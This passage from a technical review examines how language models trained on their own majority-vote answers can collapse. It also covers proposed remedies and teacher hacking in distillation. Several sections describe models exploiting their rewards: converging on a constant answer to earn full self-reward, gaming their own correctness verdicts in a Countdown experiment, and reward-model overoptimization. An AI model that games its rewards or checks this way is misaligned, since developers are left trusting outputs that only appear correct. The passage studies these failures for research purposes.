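Under the theorem, accuracy ends at the share of questions whose initial majority answer was right, which is 60% in the example. This fits Yang and colleagues' observation that accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its ceiling. Accuracy can end below its starting point, but only if single samples are right more often than majority answers. That can happen when a model is very weak, as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was on the 2025 AIME problems, where a few samples were right but almost no majority was. The theorem can't explain the run on DAPO, in which accuracy roughly doubled and then fell almost to zero, because some majority answers must have changed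 from right to wrong during that run.

### How majority answers change

In the ten-question example, accuracy would end at 50% if one of the six correct majorities became wrong early and stayed wrong. If two did, it would end at 40%, below the initial 48%.

Chance can change which answer wins a majority vote. Suppose an answer has probability 0.6 and its only rival has 0.4. With eight samples, the number He and colleagues normally use, the rival wins the vote 29% of the time (if a coin toss settles ties). With the 1,024 samples they used to check four problems, it almost never wins, so the check removed the most obvious way for the first assumption to fail. A proof in *PowerFlow* (2026) removes this randomness by replacing each vote with the average over all possible votes. It shows that the model again converges to a single answer, but it doesn't cover training on sampled votes.

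Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out how often the initial leader loses. They trained three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with ten options, and stopped when one option reached a probability of 95%. Early in training, each vote pushes the two leading options a little closer together or further apart. Once one of them is clearly ahead it wins most votes, and its lead widens. If every option could move independently, the runner-up would win with a probability of about

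1 − Φ(*g*/(σ√η)),

where *g* is the logarithm of the ratio between the two options' initial probabilities, η is the step size, σ reflects the noise in the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A close start, a large step or noisy votes all help the runner-up.

In a network, an update that lowers one option also shifts others. The simple formula fitted the results only when Hwang and colleagues multiplied the step size by 12 to 40. A simulation that included these side effects predicted the winners much better, using only measurements taken before training.

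Questions also affect each other during training. When Hwang and colleagues trained on 64 questions together, the initially leading answer won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without sharing between questions. They chose the questions partly by how close the top two answers were, so neither figure is an estimate for an ordinary training set. A change of leader can correct a wrong answer. For one of the models, the initial leader was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions.

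In longer runs the harmful changes seem to dominate. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems while three models trained on them with majority votes. Across two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems lost accuracy and 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. On the MATH problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at or never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Problems rarely recovered once a wrong answer had taken over.

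The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Lin and colleagues found that this model got worse at 53.8% of the MATH problems, yet its average score on them rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. These results are hard to reconcile unless many of the losses were small or the score came from an earlier checkpoint. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse at only 0.8% of the same problems and newly solved 0.4%.

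### The constant answer

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* points out that a model earns the full reward even in the most extreme case, where it gives the same answer to every question. In the ten-question example, this model would score 1.00, and its accuracy would be 0.10 if that answer were right for one question.

This argument shows that the reward doesn't rule out a constant answer, but not that training will lead to one. If each of the ten questions has 1,000 possible answers, there are 1,000^10 sets of unanimous answers that earn the full reward, and only 1,000 of them use the same answer for every question. Under the one-question formula, training leads to the set made up of each question's initial majority answer.

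The penalty favours those initial majorities too, but only slightly. Under He and colleagues' objective, the penalty for moving all the probability to an answer that started at *q* is −β ln *q*. With β = 0.001, this is 0.014 for an answer that started at one in a million and 0.0005 for one that started at 0.6. Both are tiny next to a reward of 1, so the penalty would do little to stop a drift towards one answer. The drift must come from the effect of some questions on others.

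An experiment by He and colleagues shows how strong such effects can be. They sampled eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, computed the rewards once, and then made 1,024 updates with those rewards, one problem at a time. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on three separate test sets fell to zero. The formula can't predict that drop because it applies only to the training questions.

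### How errors combine in a batch

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* gives a more favourable account of the same interaction. Each training step sums the gradients from all the questions in a batch and applies the total as one update to parameters that every question shares. On two Qwen3 models, with batches of 64 or 128, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions' gradients accounted for the rest.

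Training on a wrong majority answer may therefore do little damage to the model's performance on that question. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. The researchers estimated that the majority-vote update would raise the expected gold reward on 82% of them, whereas the one-question formula predicts a fall on all of them.

To explain this, the paper splits the majority-vote update into two parts. If G is the update that gold rewards would produce on the same responses, the majority-vote update is

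(1 − *s*)G + M,

where M is at right angles to G. The number *s* is the shrinkage. It makes the useful step shorter, much as a lower learning rate would. M is the misdirection, and it takes the model somewhere the gold update would not. If R is the length of M divided by the length of G, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

(1 − *s*)/√((1 − *s*)² + R²).

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions.

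The first of the paper's two propositions describes how vectors add up. For B vectors of typical length ℓ, the squared length of the sum is

Bℓ²(1 + (B − 1)ρ),

where ρ is their average alignment, a length-weighted average of the cosines between pairs. If ρ is zero, the sum grows only with the square root of B, as a random walk does. If ρ is positive, the sum eventually grows in proportion to B, and the change comes at a batch size of about 1/ρ. For example, 256 unaligned vectors of length 1 have a sum about 16 long. With an alignment of just 0.02, the sum is about 40 long.

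The second proposition applies this to wrong majority answers. Let ε be the fraction of questions with a wrong majority, ρ_g the alignment of the gold gradients and ρ_e the alignment of the misdirecting parts of the errors. If errors and gold gradients have the same typical length, then

R² = ε · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

The table shows R when half the majority answers are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02.

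| Batch size | R if the errors share no direction (ρ_e = 0) | R if they are as aligned as the gold gradients (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

If the errors share no direction, they mostly cancel, while the common part of the gold gradients keeps adding up. A large enough batch therefore makes the misdirection negligible, even though half the answers are wrong. If the errors also share a direction, R never falls below ε√(ρ_e/ρ_g), here 0.50, however large the batch. Both propositions are identities that hold for any vectors, so the explanation depends on the value of ρ_e in real models.

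Random errors are the simplest case. Suppose they flip each gold reward independently with probability ε. A correct response then earns 1 − ε on average instead of 1, and a wrong response earns ε instead of 0, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε. At an error rate of 20%, the expected update is 60% as long as before and points in the same direction.

### Gradient measurements

The researchers stored a compressed gradient for every sampled response, which let them recompute the update under any reward without sampling again. Even two gold updates differ when they come from different questions, so the researchers needed a realistic standard of comparison. They split the questions into halves, compared the majority-vote update from one half with the gold update from the other, and corrected for the noise from using a limited number of questions. The corrected cosine estimates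 the value an unlimited batch would give, and sampling error can push it slightly above 1.

| Model | Gold against gold | Majority vote against gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
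| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

On all five models, the expected majority-vote and gold updates were indistinguishable in direction. The alignment figures for Qwen3-4B-Base fit the explanation. Gold gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.007 on the others. The corresponding averages for the majority-vote errors were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a purely random reward.

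These comparisons exclude questions the model never solves, because all its samples then earn a gold reward of zero and there is no gold gradient to compare with. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the researchers kept 164 of 256 questions. The majority vote often still produces an update on the excluded questions. With all 256 included, the corrected cosine was 0.985, still consistent with 1, but R for the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The higher value of R is closer to what would occur in training without reference answers.

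The most direct test changed the pattern of errors while holding their number fixed. The researchers gave the wrong reward to about 20% of one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they picked these responses at random, the corrected cosine with the gold update was 1.01. When they used a shared length rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, it was 0.29. When the length rule mislabeled 30% of responses, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the gold one.

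The paper concludes that the structure of the errors matters and their rate does not. That is true of random errors, but under the length rule the cosine fell from 0.77 to 0.29 to −0.13 as the error rate rose from 10% to 20% to 30%. Alignment alone doesn't predict the damage either. A learned reward model's errors were more closely aligned than the length rule's (0.054 against 0.043), yet its corrected cosine was 0.98. The size of the errors and how much of their shared part lies across the gold direction must also matter.

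### From one update to a training run

The gap grew in the majority-vote run of Qwen3-4B-Base despite the close match between updates, while in the gold run the gap stayed almost flat. Over the first 20 steps of the majority-vote run, the cosine between the two updates on the same batch rose from 0.93 to 0.97, though it dipped to 0.81 at step 10, when the gold updates also agreed poorly with each other. A second run showed the same dip in gold agreement, which the researchers could not explain. Even at a cosine of 0.97, the misdirection was about a quarter as long as the gold update. The majority-vote run also kept putting more probability on wrong majority answers, which is what the gap measures.

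To test whether the errors cancel from one step to the next, the researchers compared them at nine successive checkpoints. The average cosine between them was 0.03, against 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the gold gradients, so the errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk. By the paper's first proposition, vectors with an alignment of 0.03 start to add up systematically after about 33 steps if the alignment persists. The runs lasted only 26 steps, so they ended before the shared part of the errors could show its full effect. Longer runs would not necessarily let the errors take over soon, because the gold signal adds up faster.

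Gold training also finished ahead. At step 10, the majority answer from 64 samples was correct on 59.0% of the hardest MATH problems after gold training and 54.1% after majority-vote training, averaged over two runs for each reward. When the researchers doubled the batch to 512 questions, the figures were 58.2% and 54.5%. That difference is uncertain, but if noise within each batch were the main cause, the larger batch should have narrowed the gap more.

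The gradient measurements cover five models, but the training runs cover only Qwen3-4B-Base. The measurements also use raw gradients, whereas the optimiser rescales each parameter separately, which can change the update's direction.

### Cancellation and collapse

Held-out problems give the clearest evidence against treating each question separately. Of the 134 hardest MATH problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, 13 of those 66 (20%) had a correct one. The one-question theorem cannot account for such corrections, and resampling alone corrects about 7% of wrong majorities. Only 4% of correct majorities became wrong, which is less than resampling would produce.

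The theorem's ceiling can also fail on the training questions themselves. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites an earlier test-time training run in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on 500 MATH problems without their answers. The accuracy of its majority answers rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Some of that gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers in the expected format, but under the theorem, majority accuracy would not change.

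The batch account has its own weakness because it rests on short runs with large batches. The Qwen2.5-Math-7B run that ended in a constant answer used 16 problems a step for 1,200 steps, and errors would cancel much less well in such a run. The paper estimates that the common part of the gold gradients exceeds the part specific to each question only at batch sizes of 37 to 66, depending on the model. At a batch size of 16, a question's own gradient accounted for about 1% of the change in its output on Qwen3-4B-Base, 3% on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 26% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

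The effect of training set size is even harder for both accounts to explain. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps, it stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. The one-question theorem gives the same result for any number of questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* warns that errors may accumulate when training revisits the same questions. That would make collapse more likely on the small sets, because the model saw each of their problems far more often.

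Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation that connects the two accounts. In Ding's simplified model there are N yes/no questions, and the log-odds of "yes" on question *i* are *u*ᵢ + λ*v*. Each *u*ᵢ belongs to one question, *v* is common to all of them, and λ sets how strongly *v* affects each answer. With three samples per question, a majority vote pushes the log-odds by an average of

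F = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1),

where *p* is the probability of "yes". The push favours whichever answer is ahead. Each *u*ᵢ receives only 1/N of the training, but *v* collects the pushes from every question.

If half the questions lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", the pushes on *v* cancel, much as the errors do in a batch. But this balance is unstable while the model is undecided, with probabilities roughly between 0.21 and 0.79. In that range, a chance shift towards "yes" strengthens the pushes from the "yes" questions and weakens those from the "no" questions, so the shift grows. Once the answers are more confident, the shift dies away. Collapse therefore depends on whether the shift becomes large enough to flip answers before the questions settle. With more questions, each one settles more slowly, so the shift has longer to grow.

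The critical number of questions is approximately

ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F\*/F₀)),

where δ is the size of the initial chance shift, F₀ is the size of the push at the start and F\* is its maximum. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 0.62 for each preferred answer, the threshold was about 536 questions. Doubling λ cut it to about a fifth. The similarity to He and colleagues' threshold is a coincidence of the chosen λ, but the pattern is the same, with small sets stable and large ones not.

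Ding also tested the idea in a small Transformer (the type of network that language models use) that learned to compare the sums of two groups of three digits. A version in which no parameter could push all answers the same way never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias almost every run collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause the failure, at least in a small network. Forecasts based on the network before reward training ranked runs well by risk of collapse, but they matched the outcome in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

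Shared errors can take forms other than a constant answer. Ding added a bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced across questions, and the network stopped giving the same answer every time. Its accuracy still fell to chance, because its answers came to follow another pattern unrelated to the task.

Given Ding's results, both accounts could be right at different stages. Errors may cancel in every early batch, as the gradient measurements show, while a small shared drift grows until the errors stop canceling. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measured alignment only in runs that had not collapsed, so its data can't show whether the errors of a full-size language model become more aligned before its accuracy falls.

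## Experiments with remedies for self-training

A developer can't tell in advance whether the errors in a majority-vote answer key will cancel or build up. Researchers have therefore tried changing when training stops, which model writes the key, which problems it covers, how much each vote counts, and what checks the answers. Some of these changes prevent accuracy on new problems from falling, even though the gap on the training problems still grows.

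### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to keep a checkpoint from before the decline. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, with their reference answers, and used them to choose a stopping point in the run that later ended in a constant answer. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so the chosen checkpoint was close to the best one for each.

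So few labels are enough to detect a collapse because the drop in accuracy is so large. With one answer per problem, accuracy on 174 problems has a margin of error of up to about 7 points, which could hide a slow drift. Stopping early also limits the gain to the run's peak accuracy, which for the DAPO run was well below the gold run's final accuracy.

### Frozen and current labels

Storing the answer key before training removes the shortcut of answering 1 to everything, because that answer is then rewarded only on problems whose stored answer is 1. In a second experiment from the same paper, the researchers stored the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers and trained the model against them. Training was much more stable than with current votes, and accuracy was comparable. The gap between model-scored and human-grounded accuracy can still widen, though, if the model learns the stored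 key's errors.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* instead recommends taking labels from the current model. On Qwen3-4B-Base, labels from the frozen original model were nearly as accurate as current ones but reproduced far less of the update that gold labels would give. A likely reason is that the frozen labels are wrong on problems where the model has since improved. Suppose the frozen label is 12, and the current model gives the correct answer, 15, in 28 of 32 samples and 12 in the other four. The frozen label rewards the four wrong samples and penalises the 28 correct ones, while a majority vote over the current samples would give the same rewards as the gold label. If no sample gives 12, every sample earns zero reward and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

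These findings are compatible because one concerns accuracy over a whole run and the other concerns the content of single updates. The usual optimisers largely compensate for updates that are uniformly too short, so training with a frozen key could recover less of the gold update at each step and still reach similar accuracy. The frozen key's disadvantage should grow as the model moves further from the one that wrote the key.

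*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge, a model that reads two responses to a question and picks the better one, using labels that combine its current verdicts with earlier labels. At each pass through the data, the judge gives eight verdicts on a pair, each scored −1 or +1. The program adds their average to the average of the pair's earlier labels, and the sign of the total becomes the new label. For example, if the current average is −0.25 and the past average is +0.5, the total is +0.25 and the label is +1. There is no reward when the total is zero. If every earlier label was +1, even eight verdicts of −1 bring the total to zero, so the label can't reverse in a single pass.

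Qwen3-8B averaged 70.9% on five benchmarks before training, 71.7% after training on majority-vote labels, 72.2% with the combined labels and 72.5% with human labels. The full method reached 73.5%, but most of its advantage over majority voting came from an extra reward for written critiques that resembled the model's other critiques of the same pair. The judge trained for only four passes, so the results don't show whether older labels prevent a later collapse.

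### Easier problems and smaller sets

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* also describes training on only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, ranked either by the original model's accuracy, which requires reference answers, or by the share of its samples that gave the majority answer, which doesn't. With either ranking, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for three passes without collapsing and became about as accurate as it did with gold rewards on all of DAPO. At 16 problems a step, three passes take about 1,090 steps, well past the point where the run on the full set began to decline. Qwen3-14B-Base didn't collapse on these problems either, although they were selected using the smaller model's answers.

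The average self-reward quickly approached 1 and then settled at around 0.9. Most samples therefore already agreed, which put little pressure on the model to take a shortcut. The paper acknowledges that collapse could still occur with more training, so this remedy may only delay it.

Very small training sets also limit the damage, but in a different way. When He and colleagues repeated their comparison of set sizes with three random seeds, Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed every time on 512 problems but never on 32. They suggest that the model memorises the answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the trained model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems.

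A harsher test used 32 training problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and held more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, while the majority-vote reward kept climbing. Despite this divergence on the training problems, accuracy on the AIME 2024 and AMC problems still improved.

In test-time training, however, the training problems are the ones the developer wants to solve. The model trained by He and colleagues did improve on its 40 AMC training problems, but the 2025 AIME run in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* used an even smaller set and ended at zero. A small set offers little protection if the majority answers to those problems are wrong.

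### Discounting doubtful majorities

Taking more samples makes a vote steadier. In the same paper, validation accuracy on the AMC problems was more stable with 64 samples per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct than with 16. But if a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) identifies a reason why weak majorities do so much harm. A common form of the update divides each sample's advantage, its reward minus the average, by the standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If a fraction *f* of the samples earns the reward, each of them receives a weight of

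√((1 − *f*)/*f*).

This is 0.33 when 90% of the samples agree and 3 when only 10% do. Summed over all samples, the upward push is proportional to √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so an answer with 10% of the votes gets as much reinforcement as one with 90%. The paper's method, SCRL, accepts a majority answer only if the votes are concentrated on it and it is well ahead of the other answers. Otherwise, it gives no positive rewards and trains only on answers it marks as wrong.

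Lin and colleagues base their method, TTRL-Guard, on the flip rate, the share of recent steps in which a problem's majority answer changed. While the flip rate is high, the method reduces the reward for the majority answer and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a contested problem settles on a dominant answer, the method randomly skips some updates on that problem. They compared TTRL-Guard with plain majority voting and with SCOPE, a 2025 method that weights votes by the model's confidence, and averaged the scores over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the AMC and 500 MATH problems.

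| Model | Before | Majority vote | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.5% | 59.7% |

About two thirds of TTRL-Guard's advantage over majority voting on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. On the Llama model, 28.0% of problems still got worse with TTRL-Guard, down from 60.2% without it.

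It is also unclear why the method works. On the MATH problems, 41.1% of the Llama model's samples were correct while the flip rate was high, but only 3.3% were correct after the flip rate had collapsed. The program therefore shrinks rewards while correct answers are still common. Slower updates may help simply by delaying when a wrong answer becomes dominant.

Yang and colleagues also weight votes by confidence and make smaller updates on problems with very few distinct answers. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 51.6% to 53.8%, but closed only a small part of the gap to gold-reward training. *MS-TTRL* (2026) points out that most such methods still depend on how often the model gives each answer, whether to choose the label or to estimate confidence in it. These methods can discount a low-confidence majority answer, but they have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer that the model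 gives often and with high confidence.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) considers a developer who pays for some correct labels, and compares several rules for choosing which wrong majority answers to replace with reference answers. An "oracle" rule, which uses information a developer wouldn't normally have, substantially eased collapse. Every rule replaced only wrong labels, so this result suggests that some errors do much more harm than others, as the gradient measurements also indicate.

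### Checks outside the model

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds such evidence by running code. A small coding model reads the problem and one sampled solution, then writes a Python program to recompute the answer. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, the solution counts as several votes (five in the main experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B); otherwise it counts as one. The answer with the most votes becomes the key.

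Across five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on AIME 2024, the AMC and MATH by 1.5 to 2.9 points over plain majority voting. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. It achieved half of that gain, reaching 18.3%, when the coding model judged the solutions without running any code.

The check was weak. Its verdict on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's solutions was right 73% of the time, but only a quarter of the solutions that passed were correct, and only about half of the correct solutions passed. These figures imply that about 13% of all the solutions were correct, so rejecting every solution would have given the right verdict 87% of the time.

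The check still helped because wrong solutions passed only about half as often as correct ones. If each pass counts as five votes, a correct solution is worth 3.1 votes on average and a wrong one 1.9. Suppose a wrong answer leads the correct one by 14 votes to 10. If the check's errors don't depend on the answer, the correct answer wins after weighting, by an average of 31 votes to 27. But if the wrong answer leads by 20 votes to 9, it still wins, by 39 to 28. This may be why verification changed the majority answer in only 5.4% of cases on AIME 2024, where wrong majorities were most common, compared with 12.9% on MATH.

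A poor checker can reduce accuracy. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote the checking programs, average accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for plain voting. Many of its programs printed the answer from the solution they were supposed to check. Ignoring all solutions that failed the check was also less reliable than giving each of them one vote, because the check rejected many correct solutions.

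The clearest benefit came on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A model translated each solution into logical constraints, and the Z3 solver tested them. Majority-vote training lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with the solver's checks raised it to 78.5%.

If a program can check every answer, training doesn't need a vote. Examples from He and colleagues include integrals checked numerically at sampled points, code run against tests, and formal proofs checked in Lean. These checks don't become less reliable as the model changes, and the model can't raise its reward just by agreeing with itself. But tests can miss bugs, and a proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement matches the original question.

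He and colleagues also tried having the trained model check its own solutions. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After writing a solution, the model answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its verdict set the reward. Agreement between these rewards and the gold rewards fell at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own verdicts, then recovered and stabilised above 50%. Meanwhile, the gold reward kept rising. The accuracy of an instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B rose from just above 60% to more than 80%.

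He and colleagues class this as an external reward because arithmetic is easy to verify, but the model being trained still does the checking. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two versions of the checking prompt, whereas a calculator's result would not have depended on the prompt. The comparison was also lenient, because the only competing reward that didn't use reference answers was trajectory-level entropy, which had already led to repetitive text in their earlier tests.

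### Warning signs that need no labels

Several signals can show that a model has changed, but none measures correctness. The distance from the original model jumped when the full DAPO run collapsed and stayed much lower on the easy third. However, there is no obvious threshold for this distance. In He and colleagues' experiments, runs on 512 problems collapsed at only about twice the distance of the stable runs on 32, and training with gold rewards also moves a model away from the original.

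Entropy, the randomness of the model's output, has fallen in some runs and risen in others. In He and colleagues' runs, it fell faster with majority-vote rewards than with gold rewards. It rose late in the majority-vote run in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, and in the model that ended up answering 1 to everything. He and colleagues also found that models that started with higher entropy collapsed sooner than further-trained versions of the same models. They conclude that entropy is a consequence of training and can't predict whether training will help.

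Vote concentration directly measures the model's confidence. In the *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* run, it kept rising while the accuracy of the majority answers stayed flat. It approached 100% both in He and colleagues' 32-problem run, where accuracy stayed high, and in the 2025 AIME run that ended at zero accuracy.

The flip rate gives an earlier warning. Lin and colleagues found that it peaked and then fell before accuracy visibly dropped, and that this signal was most useful when the model initially solved 30% to 70% of the problems. But majority answers also stop changing when a model settles on the right ones, so a developer can use a falling flip rate to decide when to check the answers but can't tell from it whether they are right.

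Ye and colleagues tracked the number of distinct final answers in a batch. This count is better at revealing a model that gives the same answer to every problem, because unrelated problems rarely share an answer. It would not reveal a model that confidently gives a different wrong answer to each problem.

The model collapse step, which He and colleagues use to compare models, can't be used to set a safe length for a full run either. When they varied the batch size and the number of samples, the order in which seven models collapsed stayed fairly stable, but the steps at which they collapsed changed.

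## Distillation experiments with a simulated ground truth

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a summary or translation is good. To measure divergence on tasks like these, some researchers use a third model as the ground truth. They train the teacher on that model's outputs, train the student to imitate the teacher, and compare the student with both models at every checkpoint. Language models assign an explicit probability to any text, so the only noise in these comparisons comes from the choice of texts.

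### Reward models in place of people

The design comes from work on reward models, which score responses. Developers normally train these models on people's choices between pairs of responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to make these choices instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold reward although a model produced it.

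The gold reward first rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. With best-of-*n* sampling, where the proxy picks the highest-scoring of *n* responses, the gold reward followed

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

and with reinforcement learning it followed

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving β therefore doubles both distances and the maximum gain. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the peak. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

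If regressional Goodhart were the only effect and the noise in the proxy were independent and normally distributed, the gold reward would have kept rising instead of falling. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different form or another kind of Goodhart effect was at work. They also found that a penalty for moving away from the original model acted much like early stopping. It didn't raise the gold reward at a given distance from that model, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

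A newer version of the experiment asks how much a larger set of comparisons helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many responses whose quality varies normally with standard deviation σ. If K is the divergence allowed from the original model, M the number of comparisons and *p* the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

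σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2*p*M)}).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit, and more data raises it very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(ln M) by only 40%. In the experiments with the smallest proxy, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and ln M accounted for 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law on human preferences.

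### Teacher hacking

*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to distillation. It defines teacher hacking as a student moving closer to the teacher but further from the ground truth as training continues. Both distances were measured on held-out prompts, where overfitting would increase the student's distance from the teacher.

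A single yes/no prediction shows how a student can move closer to its teacher while moving away from the truth. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.7 and the teacher gives it 0.8. The table shows a student that starts at 0.6 and learns to match the teacher, with distance measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Student's probability of "yes" | Distance from teacher | Distance from truth |
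|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.092 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 | 0.026 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.028 |

As the student moves toward the teacher, it first gets closer to the truth, then moves away and ends up further from it than when it started. A developer who saw only the middle column would think training had gone perfectly.

Tiapkin and colleagues used Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter instruction-following model, as the ground truth. The teachers and students were older T5 models with 77, 250 or 800 million parameters. The prompts came from XSum (news summarization), WMT-14 (English-to-German translation) and Natural Instructions (a broad collection of tasks). Flan-T5-XL first answered between 25,000 and 100,000 prompts from each dataset, and both teacher and student trained on its answers. The teacher then answered 200,000 to 500,000 prompts, once each. The student trained on these stored responses for 50 epochs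 (passes through the data), learning to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

On XSum, as the 250-million-parameter student approached the 800-million-parameter teacher, it first approached the truth too, then moved away from it, so the plot of one distance against the other was U-shaped. The stored responses caused the same divergence on the other two datasets and with two other measures of distance in the training objective. The divergence didn't appear if training stopped after one to three epochs, when the distance from the truth was still stable.

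Teacher hacking also didn't appear when the teacher or the student wrote new responses for every batch. The student's distances from the teacher and from the ground truth both fell throughout the 50 epochs. Students trained this way generally came closer to both than those trained on stored responses, so close imitation can't have been harmful in itself. The harm came from repeating the same limited set of responses, which suggests that teacher hacking is more closely related to overfitting than its definition implies.

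The variety of prompts mattered for the same reason. Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of stored responses constant but used only a half or a fifth of the prompts, with two or five responses to each. On XSum, the training loss and the distance from the teacher hardly changed, but students ended up further from the ground truth. Less variety also hurt students on Natural Instructions but made almost no difference to translation, perhaps because the translation prompts are short sentences that vary little. Keeping all the prompts and storing two or three responses to each helped on all three datasets.

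A developer doesn't need to replace all the stored data. When the student generated 10% of the training batches afresh, its distance from the truth levelled off instead of growing. When it generated 50%, the problem disappeared.

Tiapkin and colleagues also describe a warning sign that developers can check without access to the truth, because it depends only on the student's distance from the teacher. With fresh responses, that distance fell as a power of training time, which is a straight line on log-log axes. With stored responses, the curve bent away from the line at about the time teacher hacking began. But a bend can have other causes. When the 800-million-parameter teacher trained the smallest student on stored responses, the student's distance from the teacher rose slightly on new prompts, which is ordinary overfitting. With the 250-million-parameter teacher, that distance stagnated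 while the student moved away from the truth, and the researchers counted this as teacher hacking even though their definition requires the distance to fall. A bend is a reason to stop and have people check some outputs, but it can't identify the fault.

Using a model as the ground truth limits all these results. Flan-T5-XL writes imperfect summaries, and a student that learned to write better ones would be scored as moving away from the ground truth. The distances measure how closely a student imitates one model, so they can't be converted into human-grounded accuracy. The models are also small and old, all come from the T5 family, and are first trained on the simulated ground truth's outputs, an advantage a real student might not have. The experiments show that teacher hacking can happen and that repeated data can cause it, but they offer little guidance on how many epochs are safe for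 a current model.

### Teachers that score wrong solutions higher

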